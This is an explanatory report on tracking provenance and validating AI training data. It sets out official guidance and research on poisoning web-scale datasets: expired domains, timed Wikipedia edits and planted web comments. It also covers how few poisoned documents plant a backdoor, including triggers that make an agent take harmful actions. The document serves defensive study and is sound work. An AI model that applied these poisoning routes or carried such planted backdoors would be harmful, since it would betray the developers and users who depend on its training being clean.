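# Data Provenance Tracking and Continuous Validation of AI Training Data

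## What are data provenance, lineage and validation, and why are they security matters?

Data provenance is the record of who made a piece of data, where and when someone obtained it, and on what terms. Archivists and art dealers have long kept such records. Developers of artificial intelligence need them because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Nobody can inspect the finished model to see which example taught it what. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies, argues that because a model learns from its data how to make decisions, anyone who can tamper with the data can tamper with the decisions. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government, likewise counts a system's dependence on data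 as part of its attack surface, the places where an outsider can get at it.

### A page that is genuine and wrong

Lineage is the recorded chain of steps, such as filtering or translation, that turned source data into the data a model trained on. Authenticity means that data come from the party named as their source, and integrity means that they have not changed since a stated moment. Validation is testing data against stated expectations of format, statistics, source or content before use. Sanitisation is removing or altering any data found suspect in the process.

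Suppose a town museum's web page mistakenly gives 1887, instead of 1878, as the year the local bridge opened. A developer's crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) fetches the page and stores its address, the download date and the licence. It also computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The provenance record is correct, and the page is authentic because the museum did write it. Six months later the hash still matches, so integrity holds, and the lineage log accurately lists every step the text went through. But the year is still wrong. The page will pass a test of format or language. Only a test of content, such as a comparison with other pages about the bridge, could flag the error, and sanitisation would then mean deleting the page or correcting the year.

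If someone with a stolen password changed the year on 2 March, the line would no longer be authentic, because the museum did not write it, but the crawler could not detect this. The hash from 3 March would be computed from the altered page, so it would keep matching that page.

Content credentials are cryptographically secured metadata that travel with a media file and describe its origin and edits. The NSA and its partners accept that these credentials give context for judging whether a file is authentic but cannot show whether its content is true. InterPARES Trust's *provenance*, an entry in an archivists' terminology database, quotes the World Wide Web Consortium's similar definition of provenance as information that people can use to assess quality, reliability or trustworthiness, which leaves the assessment to them.

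Actual usage is looser than these definitions. NNLM's *Data Provenance*, a page from the US Network of the National Library of Medicine, gives "data lineage" as another name for provenance. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines provenance both broadly, as the whole chronology of a thing's origin, ownership, location and changes, and narrowly, as metadata about its source. RAND's *Data Provenance*, from the US research institute, adopts an IBM definition that includes every transformation of the data. This ambiguity matters to buyers of datasets. A buyer who asks only for "provenance" might get a full statement of the sources with no account of how the supplier filtered the data, or a detailed processing log that starts from a file of unknown origin.

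"Integrity" is similarly ambiguous. The May 2025 guidance borrows its definition from a US intelligence lexicon, which uses the word for the degree to which people can trust data, given their provenance, lineage and conformity with an organisation's rules. The lexicon adds a narrower meaning for data in transit, which is that they have verifiably not been changed unexpectedly. A hash can establish integrity only in this narrower sense.

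### The path of training data

Data for a large language model pass through roughly eight steps, though developers repeat some and reorder others. Different people can change the data at each step.

| Step | What happens | Who can change the data |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Crawlers download web pages; staff license archives or download datasets that others compiled | Anyone who can edit a source page, whoever now owns its web domain, and the compilers of outside datasets |
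| Filtering | Software drops spam, broken text and pages that score badly for quality | The developer's staff, and whoever supplied the filtering software |
| Deduplication | Software removes copies and near-copies | Staff, and any intruder who can write to the data store |
| Mixing | Engineers decide what share of the whole each source gets | The engineers who set the shares |
| Pretraining | The model learns general abilities by predicting the next piece of text across the whole mixture | Anyone who can write to the store between the last check and the run |
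| Fine-tuning | A shorter round of training on a smaller set of chosen examples shapes the model for its job | The writers of the examples, including contractors, and publishers of ready-made sets |
| Feedback | People, or another model, rate answers, and training favours the kind that rate well | Raters, users whose reactions the developer collects, and whoever controls the rating model |
| Model-generated data | Another model writes new examples, which developers feed into earlier steps | Whoever trained or altered that model, and anyone who changed its training data |

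Outsiders can most easily tamper with training data during collection and feedback, when the developer takes in material from the public. Between those stages, the data sit in the developer's own systems, and the danger comes from insiders and intruders. The NSA and its partners tell whoever acquires data to guard against both groups from the moment of ingestion. They also ask for user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data, which is easy to neglect because a thumbs-up button doesn't look like a way to attack a model.

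Mixing is unusual because it changes no text. If an engineer doubles the share of one source, that source has more influence on the model, but every file keeps its hash. Only a lineage record that includes the proportions would show the change.

As the last row of the table shows, the path can extend beyond what any one developer can see. The agencies warn that bad material can compromise both the model trained on it and later models built on that model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand clean examples therefore still inherits someone else's data. MITRE lists unclear model provenance as a supply-chain concern for this sort of reason.

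### Poisoning, error and drift

Data poisoning is deliberately inserting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Some poisoning simply makes the model worse. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can perform as well as a clean one, so a developer who tests it on ordinary questions may find nothing wrong. Poisoning can also be inexpensive. The agencies put the cost of an effective attempt on one public image dataset at 60 dollars.

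Poisoning differs from error in intent, which the data does not show. The museum's wrong year looks the same whether a tired volunteer or a vandal typed it. The guidance lists missing metadata, statistical bias and unintended duplicates under maliciously modified data, though none of them requires malice. A filter should catch a bad record either way, but the response afterwards depends on the cause. An error calls for a correction, while a suspected poisoning calls for a search through everything else from the same source, which is possible only if someone recorded that source.

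Data drift is change over time in the statistical properties of incoming data. It can happen without an attacker, for example when people adopt new slang or a hospital buys a different scanner. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change in a system's behaviour more likely means drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model.

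The rule is weak. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, an upstream switch from miles to kilometres, would appear overnight. An attacker can also make changes slowly. And because a backdoor doesn't affect ordinary performance, there might be no change to observe until someone uses the trigger. The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to look at first, but a gradual change is not evidence that the data are clean.

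The agencies advise operators to retrain regularly on current data, the usual remedy for drift, but each retraining adds data that did not exist when the developer checked the original set.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published the guidance on 22 May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, 2025). The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, though some of the advice is for the companies that build large models. Its recommendations are not binding.

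The agencies divide the risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Supply chain risks involve data that outsiders collected or compiled, which may already be wrong when received, and data that the recipient later fails to protect. The agencies see these risks at all six stages of a system's life, from planning to daily operation. They see malicious modification as a risk from the collection stage onwards, and drift as a risk only once a system is in use.

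The NSA and its partners advise organisations to prefer authoritative sources, trace where data originated and log the path data take through the system. The log should be kept in a cryptographically signed database that lets people add entries but not change past ones, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. Even a routine edit, such as cropping an image, should produce a new entry documenting the change if the edited version will be kept.

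Hashes detect alteration in storage or in transit, and digital signatures also identify who signed the data. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check, so it ties a file's content to a particular signer. The agencies want the original version of a dataset to be signed, and each revision to be signed by the person who made it, using methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also want each dataset signed when it is ingested. When a training run begins, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

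These measures protect data from the time it is first signed. The agencies offer much less guidance on the condition of data before then. They say buyers should verify "as much as possible" that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material, and should consider requiring formal certification from suppliers. But the certificate they describe covers only *known* compromised data, so it doesn't cover problems the supplier hasn't noticed. The agencies also say that prescribing precise methods for filtering web-scale data is currently impractical, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

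The advice on hashes does not work for pages that a crawler gathers straight from the web, because there is no trusted compiler and no original version to hash. For these pages, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between websites, such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. They recommend that organisations without the resources for due diligence avoid crawled data until some trust infrastructure exists.

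Developers should sanitise training data regularly, and especially before any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. This includes every training run and every fine-tuning, even a small update from user ratings or fine-tuning on a few hundred documents. A dataset that passed in January should be checked and cleaned again before its next use in June, even if its hash has not changed.

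### Where "continuous rather than periodic" comes from

The demand for continuous validation often comes up in discussions of NIST's AI guidance, and its wording comes from a trade article, Dataversity's *Examining the Implications of NIST’s New Cybersecurity, Privacy, and AI Guidance*. The article tells data teams that "validation and sanitization processes must become continuous rather than periodic" and that they should monitor their sources for signs of trustworthiness. It discusses a NIST programme that, according to the institute's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, and AI* page, helps organisations adapt their risk management to AI. The programme has since produced a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which asks organisations to maintain the provenance of AI datasets and to record any change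 to training data.

The article cites nothing for that sentence. The sentence appears in a summary of the May 2025 guidance, so a reader could easily take it for the agencies' own position. The article is also unreliable as a paraphrase elsewhere. It describes drift as sudden shifts in the data, whereas the agencies write that drift usually begins with small, seemingly insignificant degradations.

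In the guidance, the NSA and its partners use the word "continuous" for risk assessment and for monitoring a system's accuracy and performance. For training data, they ask instead for "regular" audits, and they say compilers of web datasets should carry out "periodic checks" by downloading the listed material again to see whether it has changed. In their view, how often to check a working model's data for updates depends on the system. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare, they want continuous monitoring of the model together with direct analysis of its input data.

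No official text backs the phrase itself, then, though official guidance does support something close to it. The guidance ties checks to events rather than dates, calling for sanitisation before every adjustment of parameters and for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. A team that fine-tunes every week would have to check every week, which is stricter than an annual audit but much looser than checking around the clock. This also fits the most defensible meaning of continuous validation, which is checking whenever the data, their sources or knowledge of threats change. The agencies' wording covers new data directly, and the compilers' repeat downloads cover changed sources. New knowledge of threats is covered only by the advice to keep risk assessments going and to improve security as threats evolve. The agencies never expressly tell a developer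 to re-examine an old dataset because someone has published a new attack.

The other half of the article's sentence, about monitoring sources for signs of trustworthiness, has less support. The agencies call judgements about which domains to trust for crawled web data "ad-hoc and insufficient".

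## How does bad data get into a training set, and how little is enough?

An outsider who wants to change a model through its training data has to get material into the dataset, and enough of it to affect the model. For years most researchers assumed that the attacker could already edit the dataset, and studied only the damage that followed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get material in, both of which depend on how people publish large datasets.

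### Addresses that outlast their owners

Many large image datasets list web addresses and captions instead of including the images, because storing and distributing the images would be expensive and might breach copyright or privacy. Developers must download the images themselves, sometimes years after the curator compiled the list. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address returns during that interval, so the developer downloads a different image from the one the curator saw.

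This is possible because people rent web domains and sometimes stop paying. If the museum from the earlier example let its domain lapse, a stranger could take it over and put anything at the old addresses, while the list stayed the same. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten public datasets and priced the lapsed ones. For 60 dollars, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. The agencies' 60-dollar figure comes from this estimate.

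That share of LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures. The researchers swapped only 1,000 images in their own copy, trained an image model on it, and got the model to mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released during the study, a buyer with 1,000 dollars could already have controlled 0.1% of its images, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its curators took to compile it. Developers also keep using old lists. The researchers bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. If curators published a hash of each image, downloaders could reject any that had changed.

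### Edits caught by a snapshot

Wikipedia discourages crawling of its live pages, so it publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on those snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot captures a page before they do, the vandalised text stays in that snapshot permanently. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a bad edit just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the correction comes too late.

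Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of public edit histories, without making any edits themselves, to estimate how often a bad edit would still be in place when a Wikipedia snapshot was taken. Their estimate was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. Across the 35 other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%. The smaller editions, which developers of non-English models rely on most, tend to have more predictable snapshots. Wikipedia could reduce this risk by delaying its snapshots or shuffling their order.

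The researchers calculated that if someone made one bad edit to each Wikipedia article, an average of about 6.5% of those edits would end up in the snapshot. People tend to quote this figure without its qualifications. The NSA and its partners, for example, write that attackers would be able to poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The researchers expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that, and their calculation used the best timing, chosen with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent vandal could try again. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how exposed a single article is, but a poor one to how much of the encyclopedia anyone could spoil at once.

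The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried out split-view poisoning, meaning domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they compared the old and new pictures by visual similarity and found one such domain. A speculator had bought it and was answering every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious.

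They therefore had no evidence of a real attack. But they checked only two datasets, one of them by sampling, and didn't look for frontrunning. Their downloads of LAION-400M also stop in 2022, so the check can't show whether anyone has used either method since.

### Comments under other people's articles

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text for language models, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could add text to this much larger source through the comment sections under articles.

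They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced some of the real comments with their own text, in saved copies only, and put those copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the extracted pages got through the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

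0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At around that rate, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 documents into the final collection. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would skip them, and the work would be less than it sounds. But the attacker may need more attempts than this, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and so could not count the comments that moderators and anti-spam software would have stopped. Commercial developers may also filter their data differently from Dolma 3.

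The same method ruled out advertisements as a route for bad data. Ads also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but browsers load them separately, and their text does not appear in the plain text that developers extract for training.

### The number of documents matters, not the share

The 250 in that calculation comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage would require an attacker to supply more text as models grow, and eventually an unrealistic amount. Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage.

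The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times. The documents were meant to train in a deliberately crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared.

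To test whether a model had learned the backdoor, researchers had it continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for the backdoor to work at any size.

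| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Smallest number that worked (of 100, 250 and 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 250 |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the result stays the same. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the lower share of poison. That can't be the full explanation, though, because doubling the clean text for a model of the same size didn't protect it either.

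In a second experiment with a similar result, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the share, the model learned the backdoor once it had seen a certain number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 stays roughly the same as the dataset grows, but it changes with other training conditions. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them to succeed. In one set of fine-tuning runs, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example adjusts the model.

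The main experiment also has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers also did not put the models through realistic post-training, the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant. The experiment therefore shows how easily a model picks up a backdoor, but provides much less evidence about whether a finished product would still have it.

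Still, the result makes the routes above look more worrying, even though poisoned Wikipedia articles would be a tiny percentage of a modern training set. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of them could be poisoned, which is far more than 250.

### Fine-tuning takes fewer still

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor to work. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that made it switch to German. At all three dataset sizes tested, this backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data held somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

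They fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent 0.9^b equals 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for *b* shows that the number needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. With these coefficients, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the curve is more useful for showing how flat the relationship is than for predicting exact numbers.

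One person could write 90 examples in a few days. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and a hostile person could take such a job. It is unclear whether this would work in practice, and Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied it less than poisoning through the web. A contractor has to pass whatever review the developer applies, and the developer knows who wrote what.

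There is a similar gap for user feedback. In earlier experiments that Souly and colleagues review, researchers planted backdoors by directly altering people's ratings of answers. These experiments didn't measure how many hostile users it would take to shift the ratings of a live product with millions of honest users.

More recent work has studied model-generated data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 to write poisoned fine-tuning sets and trained four models on them. The poison could pass from the model that wrote the data to the model trained on it, and could survive defences that work on the data alone. This kind of attack is therefore technically plausible for anyone who controls the generating model or publishes a ready-made dataset. The results don't show how often developers would use such a dataset without knowing who made it.

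### Backdoors that have to survive further training

Two studies from 2026 take up what the gibberish experiment left out: more consequential behaviour, and the training that comes afterwards.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Three rounds of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action. In the most successful version, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. With a different kind of trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

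Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, one two-hundredth of the original amount, the success rate for the weaker kind of trigger dropped from 20% to 1.4%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. An intermediate amount produced an even lower rate, 0.8%, which the researchers attributed to noise.

The total amount of text was the same in all of these runs, so the count and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and we can't tell which of them mattered. The results therefore don't refute the near-constant number. But 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, gave an attacker very little. A harmful action that has to survive clean post-training seems to need far more poison than a crude disruption measured straight after pretraining. Even 1.4% would still be a serious fault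 in a product with many users.

Graf and colleagues tested a milder attack and found that, before fine-tuning, planted comments could make a model favour one company over its competitor. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and a hundredth of that amount raised it by 11. After fine-tuning on clean data, the shift from the larger amount was 2.6 points.

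The two studies found opposite effects of model size. In the agent experiments, larger models retained the backdoor better, while in the comment experiments they lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning. The models and the training differed, so the results needn't conflict. Perhaps ordinary conversations overwrite a general opinion about car makers or airlines, whereas clean post-training data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so doesn't train the model to unlearn it. Neither study tested that explanation. For now, it seems unsafe to assume that the largest commercial models are either more or less resistant than those tested.

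Gibberish-style poison has the best evidence behind it, but it may also overstate the danger because it is one of the easier kinds to remove. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

In their joint guidance of May 2025, the NSA and its partners recommend adding more training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned samples are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that the amount of clean data hardly matters.

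The advice does hold for one kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general loss of quality instead of backdoors. They trained models on text with varying amounts of random corruption and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned *share* of the data, and C and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces the damage, by an amount that depends on *a*. Halder and colleagues prove that under the usual smoothness assumptions *a* should be 2, so that halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. In their trained models, however, *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

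To explain this, they solved a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. A parameter *q* describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q+2) if the model and the dataset grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful compared with the size of the model. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage by about 37% and 65% respectively. Dilution works in both cases, but better for a developer who already has plenty of data.

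Backdoors behave differently. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested dilution in fine-tuning, using a harmless backdoor that made the model answer in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect. But with 1,500, the backdoor reached a success rate of between 42% and 62% at some point in every run, even among 400,000 clean examples. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean data gave a success rate of 0%, which suggests that, up to a point, clean data can even help a backdoor to form.

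So the agencies' advice depends mostly on their condition that the poisoned examples be few. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model trained with 100,000 clean examples learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned ones but not from 400. A developer just above such a threshold might get below it by adding data, but one with three times as much poison would gain nothing. The developer doesn't know how many poisoned examples there are, though, because if they could be identified and counted, they could also be deleted.

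Data augmentation, the method the agencies suggest, has a further problem. It means making artificial examples by slightly varying existing ones. If a developer augments a whole dataset without knowing which examples are poisoned, the new examples will include variations of the poisoned ones. The share of poisoned examples stays the same but their number rises, which makes the problem worse if the effect of poisoning depends on the number rather than the share.

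Training on clean data after the poison does seem to weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at rates that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, they put all the poison at the start, and about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The same amount of clean data mixed in with the poison had barely lowered it. A developer who doesn't know where the poison is can't arrange for it to come first, so the only option is to add a further round of clean training at the end.

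Clean post-training removes a backdoor faster if it corrects the bad behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers, and after 100 of these examples the models switched to German less than 30% of the time. But a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know which behaviour to correct. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors survived three rounds of clean post-training that did not target them.

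A final round also requires data that are actually clean. *Phantom Transfer* notes that mixing in clean data can weaken its attack if the defender has enough data to trust. To trust the data, a developer has to know where they came from and who has handled them since, which collecting more from the same unexamined sources can't establish.

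## What does a provenance record contain, and how is it made?

A provenance record is most useful in a form that software can search. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, sets out PROV, a general model for such records. Newer formats for AI datasets reuse PROV, although it was not written for AI.

### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three basic types. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to record, such as a web page, a file or a dataset. An activity, such as a crawl, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of running software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

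Named relations link them. An activity *used* an entity, a new entity *was generated by* an activity, and the new entity *was derived from* an older one. Other relations assign responsibility. For the museum's page about the bridge, a small graph might have these links:

- The crawl *used* the museum's page as it stood on 3 March.
- The raw file *was generated by* the crawl and *was derived from* the page.
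- The clean-up *used* the raw file.
- The plain text *was generated by* the clean-up and *was derived from* the raw file.
- The clean-up *was associated with* an extraction program, which *acted on behalf of* the developer's data team.

People can follow the links from the plain text back to the page or, if they learn that a vandal altered the page, forward to the text.

Entities in PROV have some fixed aspects, so one object can count as several entities. W3C gives the example of a car in Boston and the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge. Likewise, the museum's page before and after the edit of 2 March counts as two entities, although the address is the same. If a record holds only the address, readers can't tell which version it refers to, and split-view poisoning depends on that ambiguity.

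Derivation is hard to establish because an activity can use one file and generate another without the first influencing the second. Similarly, a painting does not derive from a colour that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. W3C does not specify how to decide whether there was an influence, so a "was derived from" statement is always someone's claim.

### One page through a pipeline

W3C kept PROV general, so it doesn't list fields for training data. The table below shows one way to apply it to an invented pipeline. The developer doesn't have enough French text, so a model translates the museum's English page.

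The record for each step should include the date, the software version, and the identifier and hash of each input and output. The last column lists what else the record needs.

| Step | What happens to the page | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A crawler downloads it | Full address, redirects, the server's response, any licence on the page |
| Stripping markup | Software extracts the text from the page's code | Extraction settings, and the part of the page each passage came from |
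| Deduplication | Software finds 12 copies of the text and keeps one | The matching rule, the reason for keeping that copy, the addresses and hashes of the other 11 |
| Quality scoring | A classifier gives the text 0.81, and the cut-off is 0.7 | The score, the cut-off, and the data that trained the classifier |
| Translation | A model writes a French version | The exact model, the prompt and the settings |
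| Mixing | Engineers triple the share of French text, so the page appears three times | The weight of each source, the number of repeats, the random seed used for sampling |
| Tokenisation | Software turns the text into tokens and packs it into a file with other documents | The tokeniser's vocabulary, and where in the file each document starts and ends |

An investigator who finds the wrong date in the training files can look up its position and trace it back through the French document, the English text and the group of 12 copies to the raw page. This works only if the output of each step has the same hash as the input of the next. If someone runs an extra clean-up script before the translation and doesn't log it, the translator's input won't match any recorded output, and the developer can't connect the records from before the script to those from after it, even though both are accurate.

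A provenance record should include which part of the page the text came from, though this field is easy to leave out. Text extraction can keep reader comments, and a record with only the page's address would make a stranger's comment on a museum's page look like the museum's own writing.

Software should write these entries as it runs, because some of the facts soon disappear. For example, the museum may correct its page, and the translation model may become unavailable.

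### How much detail is enough?

Developers can keep provenance records for whole datasets, file shards (the large files that make up a dataset), single documents, or training batches (the groups of text a model processes in one training step). Records for smaller units let developers answer more precise questions but can take far more space.

A hypothetical collection of 1 billion documents with 1,000 tokens each contains 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4 terabytes of text. In this example, the documents come from 20 datasets, each shard holds 100 million tokens, and each batch holds 4 million.

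| Level | Number of records | Size of each | Total | A question it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 20 | 10 KB | 200 KB | Did we use this dataset, and on what terms? |
| File shard | 10,000 | 2 KB | 20 MB | Which files came from the faulty version of the filter? |
| Document | 1 billion | 1 KB | 1 TB | Which texts came from this domain after it changed hands? |
| Training batch | 250,000 | 32 KB | 8 GB | When did the model train on those texts, and which saved copy of it is older? |

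The record sizes are assumptions, but any reasonable sizes would still produce a jump at the document level. One kilobyte per document is enough only if the developer stores shared facts once. A document's record can point to "clean-up run 52", and the entry for that run can hold the software version and settings. If every document had its own 10 KB description of all seven steps, the records would take up 10 terabytes, more than twice the size of the text.

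Batch records are small because each one lists only about 4,000 8-byte document identifiers. These identifiers can't be traced to documents without the document records. Each pass over the collection adds more batch records, so three passes would need 24 GB.

Coarse records make it hard to remove poisoned data precisely. If the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments were scattered at random, they would land in about 247 of the 10,000 shards. Deleting those shards would discard nearly 25 billion tokens to remove 250,000, and the shard records alone might not show which 247 to delete.

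### Where the trail breaks

Deduplication keeps the text but can lose its sources. Suppose the software keeps a tourism site's copy of the museum's paragraph and discards the other 11 copies along with their addresses. A later search for the museum's domain will find nothing, although the museum's words are still in the training data. The developer also loses the count of sites that carried the paragraph, which makes it harder to check crawled data by looking for agreement between sites, as the NSA and its partners suggest. Software that removes near-copies may even treat a page with the date 1878 and a page with the date 1887 as the same text, and the model then learns the date on whichever copy the software keeps.

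When a dataset is made by merging others, the sources of those earlier datasets become hidden. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the family tree of public post-training datasets. They started with 83 popular datasets and had language models search each one's documentation, papers and code pages for statements about its sources. The models had to give evidence and a confidence level for every link between a dataset and a source. The software dropped any link whose supposed source was newer than the dataset derived from it, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. The researchers repeated this process for each source and ended up with 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

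The tree exposed overlaps that were hard to see in any single dataset. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of examples were redundant because an older dataset had entered the collection more than once. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, so the real overlap may be larger. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a benchmark for testing models. The questions came from two other datasets that had included Omni-Math, not directly from the benchmark. Poisoned examples could spread the same way, and a developer who vetted only the last dataset in the chain would miss them.

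This method depends on what dataset makers choose to write down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover a source that someone forgot to mention or concealed. A documented link also doesn't show how much of the older dataset the makers used. The links are a good guide to where to look, but someone still has to compare the text to find that out.

Paraphrase makes that comparison much harder. If a model rewrites the museum's page, the hash changes and few of the original phrases survive, but the wrong date easily could. Most planted false claims survived paraphrase in Graf and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues argue that lineage has an advantage here because a recorded link doesn't depend on similar wording. That seems right as long as someone recorded the link at the time of the rewrite. Even then, if the model received five pages about the bridge at once, the record can list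 all five but can't show which one supplied the date, or whether it came from the model's earlier training instead.

### Data that models make

When a model generates training data, the provenance record has to list that model as a source, along with its exact version, the prompt, the settings that control randomness, and the seed data (the examples or documents the model was given to work from). The record should also include the rule for deciding which outputs to keep, because keeping one answer out of ten shapes the data as much as the prompt does.

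Provenance records often omit the version of the model that generated a synthetic dataset. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked up which models had produced the synthetic datasets in a large public sample for *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. The most common entry was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%, followed by GPT-4 at 14.4%. OpenAI has run ChatGPT on many different models. If one of them turned out to have a backdoor, nobody could tell from this entry which datasets it had generated.

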